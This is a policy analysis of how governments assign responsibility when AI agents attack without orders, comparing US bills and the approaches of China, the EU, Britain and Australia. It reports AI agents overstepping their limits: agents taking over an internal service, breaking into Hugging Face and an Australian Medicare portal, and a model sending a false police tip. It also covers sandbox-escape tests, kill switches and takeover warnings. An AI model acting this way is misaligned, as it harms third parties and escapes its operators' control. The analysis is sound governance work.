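While officials were working out how to respond to AI agents that attacked without orders, people were also frequently using agents to carry out attacks. On November 30 CISA issued an alert about AI attack packages that it had already seen in numerous incidents. CISA said the packages let attackers hit more targets faster, but do not use new methods or exploit new kinds of weakness. The next day the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step program called Countershift to help organizations prepare for attacks and report them, according to *US agencies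 issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

The agencies did not argue about who was responsible. CISA told defenders what to fix, while the FBI warned about the tools and asked victims to report, largely as PPD-41 had set out ten years earlier. This division of work worked because someone with a motive was behind each attack. Greig reports, for instance, that Microsoft had seen Chinese state-backed hackers using one of the packages.

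The problem was the number of attacks. Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, the Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, Clayton's office and the FBI itself. Private companies that help victims told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told two House subcommittees in early December that Congress needed to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson, 2026, in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).

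In July an attack by hundreds of agents was remarkable. By November it looked like many others, and an analyst would reasonably assume that a criminal had launched it, which makes hostile action by an AI system harder to recognize. Attacks launched by criminals and those started by AI systems also require different responses. If an agent's operator doesn't know what it is doing, a phone call might end the attack within the hour, whereas warning a criminal would only help him hide. Somebody has to check whether a person is behind each new attack, but none of the measures taken that autumn clearly gives an agency this job.

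The Justice Department created an AI task force in early November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to be the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This should keep prosecutors' offices from working against each other, and civil enforcement could matter for careless companies. But the task force cannot change the hacking law, which still requires a person who intended to gain access.

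### Three more proposals in Congress

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to set mandatory safety standards and require independent testing, including tests of whether models try to escape from a sandbox (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

By December 4, three major proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside the two earlier bills.

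| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who would be responsible | What the government could order or require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sen. Josh Hawley | Energy Department | Testing before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu | Homeland Security, through CISA | Slowing, suspending or shutting down a system after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | New regulator in Commerce | Blocking a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
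| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | New regulator in Commerce | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | New regulator in Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast abilities grow |

The five proposals place responsibility in three departments. Some are compatible, since one agency could approve models and another could deal with attacks. But if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act along with one of the Commerce proposals, CISA and the new regulator would both have some power to stop a model, and someone would have to decide which acts first.

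The Commerce proposals mainly cover the period before a model's public release. An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act might not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Under it, government evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, giving the government the same information as the company. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so victims could seek compensation without proving that anyone at the company meant to break in. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

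### How the schemes rate

The next table applies the four-part test to each scheme, for an AI agent that attacks somebody without being told to.

| Scheme | Duty | Information | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA, though perhaps not when the agent escapes from a test | Reports within 15 days; power to demand documents | Strong over large developers, none over most users of downloaded models | CISA's existing staff, with no new money |
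| Super Intelligence Force | To study the government's responsibility and coordinate agencies | Demands immediate reports, with the system still under construction | None of its own over companies | Senior officials with other jobs |
| White House Accord | On the companies | Auditors and safety teams inside the companies | None for the government | Varies by company |
| Justice task force | To coordinate enforcement | What investigations turn up | Existing law, which looks for a guilty person | Prosecutors and FBI agents |
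| October guidance | None on any agency | Voluntary reports to three agencies | None | Specialists at all three |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator, mainly for dangerous models | Evaluations | Could block a model | Not yet built |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator, mainly before release | Evaluations and requests for approval | Could refuse approval | Not yet built |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Probably the earliest and best | Could block a model or limit its development | Not yet built |

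The Kill Switch Act comes closest to passing the test, because it names an agency and lets it act during an attack. Its main weaknesses are that CISA would usually learn of an incident after the worst was over, and that the agency would take on the work during the busiest season in its history, with fewer people than two years earlier.

None of the schemes already in effect transfers authority. Before October the government had no word for an agent that breaks its operator's limits, so this may simply be how new policy starts. But another agent could escape before officials finish their report in February.

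### One owner, many owners or no new owner

People who want a single responsible agency argue mainly that it would act faster. Someone must receive the first report, decide whether it is serious, and tell a company to stop, and these decisions go badly when several officials share the power to make them. *A proposal for an incident regime* proposes letting one agency coordinate the emergency, obtain the information to investigate it, and then require other developers to fix the same weakness. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Kill Switch Act's sponsors for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question".

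One objection to a single agency is that it would have to understand aircraft, hospitals and banks, because AI is now used everywhere. This is a good argument against one regulator for all uses of AI, but a weaker one against one agency for one kind of emergency, because CISA already helps hospitals and power companies without running either.

A more serious objection is that a single responsible agency can be wrong. If CISA decided that an attack was the work of ordinary criminals, other agencies might stop looking for a runaway agent. The theory of redundancy suggests having several agencies watch for threats and putting one in charge of only the response. A wrongful shutdown could also do great damage, since a hospital may by then depend on the same model. The Kill Switch Act would have CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the draft's section on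 emergency orders does not repeat this.

Others would leave responsibility with the agencies that already oversee each industry. Such an agency can act before anyone knows the cause, as the FAA did when it grounded flights on November 13. It also knows its industry. A power regulator, for example, knows which substations a city can do without. The cabinet-level players in RAND's exercise did not know what to disconnect first, and a sector agency could have told them.

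The sector approach works well for protecting potential victims but less well for finding the attacker. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI belonged to a closely regulated industry. The agents also used accounts on four other services, so five officials could each have had a small unexplained incident to deal with. For Y2K, Koskinen had the authority to bring his 25 groups together and ask what they were missing, and the sector approach needs someone in that role.

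One way to fill the gap would be to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to do this, with CISA as lead agency. The designation would give CISA a formal relationship with AI developers, which it lacked in July. But it is meant to protect models and data centers from attack, and an agency that regularly helps AI companies defend themselves might be slow to suspect one of them as the source of an attack on someone else.

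Many cybersecurity professionals doubt that the country needs a new body responsible for these threats. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that people are using the summer's break-ins as an excuse for arguments about doom. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, says companies can monitor their agents, limit what they may do and detect odd behavior, as defenders have long done with other software.

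Some security experts were particularly skeptical about the worst scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would keep control of the machines or escape law enforcement. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought there was no chance that Anthropic's best models could run uncontrolled, because they effectively need supercomputers that are found only in data centers.

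Tait's argument is a reason to worry less about models that copy themselves, but it does not cover what happened in July. The agents did not need to steal their own model because they attacked from OpenAI's supercomputers, and OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. Data centers also rent out computers, and an agent with stolen passwords may be able to rent one in somebody else's name.

Hartman's advice is sound, and following it would probably have prevented most of the summer's incidents. But he concedes that the controls reduce capability and speed. Competing companies therefore have a reason to skimp on them, and in July no federal agency could require them. The experts seem to recognize this, since several of them told Johnson that the lack of federal oversight was glaring. They reject a new agency built around fears of a takeover, but they want somebody to check that companies take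 ordinary precautions, so their position is closer to the case for a responsible body than it first appears.

They are also right that the people who can do this work are mostly at existing agencies. A new regulator would have to compete with the AI companies for staff, and even a small office can take a long time to fill, as the CIA found when it tried to find ten terrorism analysts in the summer of 2001. That favors giving the duty, and the money to hire, to an agency that already answers victims' calls. CISA is the obvious candidate for the victims' side. But if the agent's operator is unknown or refuses to stop it, the case needs investigators with search warrants, who work for the FBI.

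## How China, the European Union, Britain and Australia assign the same job

None of the four governments compared here has publicly named one body to handle an AI agent that attacks without orders, though they organize emergency response differently from the United States. The uncertainty over whether CISA or the FBI should do this job may therefore not be due only to America's many agencies and divided powers.

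*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, suggests the problem is widespread. It assessed 24 countries using information public by the end of August 2026. Most had reasonable institutions for overseeing AI, but fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response was also among the clearest gaps, though some countries may have secret plans.

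### China

China has the most general emergency system of the four. Since the early 2000s it has followed a scheme called "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan sets out how to respond to emergencies, and the three systems are the organizations, procedures and laws that support it. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then rescue people and contain the damage, and finally rebuild.

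The government added AI to this system in February 2025, when it published a revised national plan. According to the text printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), the plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents, which include crime and terrorism. Cybersecurity incidents count as accidents, along with fires and nuclear accidents. AI is not in any of these categories, but Zhang and colleagues write that the plan lists it among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", next to earthquakes and infectious diseases.

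If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the incident would therefore probably count as an accident, unless the police treated it as a crime. The classification matters less than it would in the United States, because the plan allows for overlap between its categories and makes someone responsible even when the cause is unknown. Local governments take charge at first, and the central leadership deals with the gravest emergencies.

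The most likely national lead is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which coordinates the response to serious cybersecurity incidents under a separate 2017 plan. It would probably also learn of them quickly. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within one hour and most other network operators within four, compared with the 72 hours that CISA's unfinished rule would allow.

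China's arrangements for AI exist mostly on paper. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that sorts AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and describes what to do in each phase. But the guide is voluntary, and the newsletter AI Safety in China notes that it mentions the most extreme risks only briefly. It is also written for companies that provide AI services, so it might not cover an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

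The closest thing to a real test came in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. On February 5 a warning about some versions appeared in a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry, according to AI Safety in China. In mid-March the national cybersecurity response team warned that outsiders could hide commands in what the agent read. The team also feared that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important data, Zhang and colleagues report. Regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies.

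Several bodies thus acted within weeks, but they were limiting the use of a known product, which is much easier than finding an unknown agent already inside somebody's network. Zhang and colleagues call China's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness "underdeveloped" and recommend regular tabletop exercises. President Xi Jinping called for AI emergency response systems in April 2025 and again in a 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), so lack of attention from the top is not the obstacle.

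### The European Union

On paper, the EU has strong powers over the companies that make AI models. Its AI Act puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of supervising general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

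Under the act, makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Zhang and colleagues list two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease companies' legal concerns about reporting. If the five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 25, ten days before the American Kill Switch Act would have required it.

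Whether the act applied is in dispute. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover the companies' tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

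The lawyers have a good argument about OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as testing that a company does outside the laboratory to gather data. Nobody at OpenAI planned to test anything on Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that the act also requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that arise from development, and that this duty would mean little if it began only at release. The argument for exemption is weaker for models already on the market, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

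Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will be acting as a product regulator. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and member states also hold most police and emergency powers. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital in Munich. The hospital must warn Germany's cybersecurity authority within 24 hours if the incident is significant. German police look for a culprit. The company, if it has noticed, reports to the AI Office in Brussels. The EU has networks through which national cyber teams help one another, but no EU body commands them, so somebody still has to connect the hospital's report with the company's.

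### Britain

Britain comes closest to deciding in advance which department is responsible for a threat. For each major risk in its national assessment, the government designates a lead department that plans for the risk, directs the central government's response and oversees the recovery. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the environment department on flooding in England. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials from other departments meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, or COBR, to support the lead department.

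The system also covers threats that nobody listed. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, is supposed to decide. American agencies had no comparable rule for suicide hijackings in 2001.

Loss of control over AI has no publicly listed lead department. The 2025 edition of the National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, includes cyberattacks on several kinds of infrastructure but no scenario in which an AI system attacks on its own. The government has treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years and does not come with an emergency plan in the same way. The classified assessment may contain more. The obvious candidate for lead department is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy and contains the AI Security Institute.

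The institute has some of the best government experts on AI models, but it is a research body that tests models with the companies' cooperation and has no emergency powers. It could advise ministers that an agent was dangerous but could not order anyone to switch it off. Ministers could try to order a shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations in an emergency if existing law is not enough. This power would not apply to a data center in Texas, and no government used it in the act's first 20 years. Any regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them.

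A single department may also be unable to cope. In 2024 the official Covid-19 inquiry recommended that Britain abandon the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country at once, and have the Cabinet Office lead the preparations instead. The health department had prepared for a disease, but the pandemic also closed schools and businesses. An AI agent loose in hospitals, banks and power companies would similarly create problems for several departments at once.

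### Australia

Of the four governments, only Australia's is known to have dealt with an AI agent breaking into one of its agencies when nobody had told it to attack. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. The government has said the files included no personal information.

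Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
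| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed that the flaw was real | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute had all heard | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at first said that Services Australia had told his office by September 15, according to Jones's *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (2026). The later date comes from the documents released to parliament.

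Australia already had a National Cyber Security Coordinator to coordinate the response to major cyber incidents, but that did not help while the email sat in an inbox for tip-offs. The staff who found it sensibly confirmed that the flaw existed, told their managers and began repairs. They handled it as a report of a weak website, but it was also the first known case in Australia of an AI agent hacking the government, and someone outside the agency needed to know at once.

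On September 24 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review with the coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered who should do what in an AI incident, how incidents should be escalated, and what AI companies should have to report. Four days later, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident".

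The government accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10 but did not publish the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. Ministers hope to introduce the legislation in 2027.

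The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to break in, a requirement that has caused difficulty for American prosecutors. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting and to explore options for the criminal law.

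The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. A new regulator would also be a poor substitute for someone who receives the first report of an incident, because its main powers, as ministers have described them, are to make companies follow the rules and punish them when they don't.

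### What an owner named in advance could do

The next table applies the four-part test to an AI agent that attacks without orders.

| Government | Duty | Information | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Local governments first; nationally, probably the internet regulator | Fast reports from victims | Broad over companies in China | Large, with little known practice on AI agents |
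| EU | AI Office for models, member states for attacks | Companies tell Brussels, victims tell national authorities | Can restrict a model; police powers are national | Divided between Brussels and 27 countries |
| Britain | No published lead, but a way to choose one | Voluntary reports from AI companies | Emergency regulations, within Britain | Strong testing institute and cyber agency |
| Australia | A coordinator for major cyber incidents | Arrived late in 2026; new reporting rules planned | Little over companies abroad | Skilled signals agency, new AI institute |

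The other governments share this gap, but they have parts of a solution that the United States lacks. The most useful is a rule for threats that nobody has listed. A government cannot assign a danger it has not imagined, but it can decide in advance who will choose the responsible agency, as Britain does, or who is in charge until one is chosen, as China does. Such a rule costs little and does not depend on anyone predicting correctly what AI agents will do. It would still need a time limit for the choice, since a committee could spend the first day of an attack discussing which agency was responsible.

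Australia's experience shows that naming a coordinator achieves little if the news doesn't reach that person. A standing instruction to forward any message from an AI company directly to the coordinator might have saved about a week. But OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days of delay. For 54 of those days it apparently did not know what its agent had done, so even a strict reporting deadline would have started only in August. Under the EU's five-day limit, Australia would have heard by August 17, almost two months after the agent had finished.

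Where the AI company is located may matter more than which agency is assigned the job. An official in Brussels, London or Canberra can fine OpenAI or restrict its products, but cannot enter its data centers in the United States. To stop an AI agent running there, the official has to persuade the company or find an American agency that can compel it. China has many AI developers of its own, so its regulators could act directly more often, but they would face the same problem with an agent running in the United States. Because Washington has not assigned the job to any agency, foreign officials do not know which one to call. After the Medicare break-in, Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was unacceptable.
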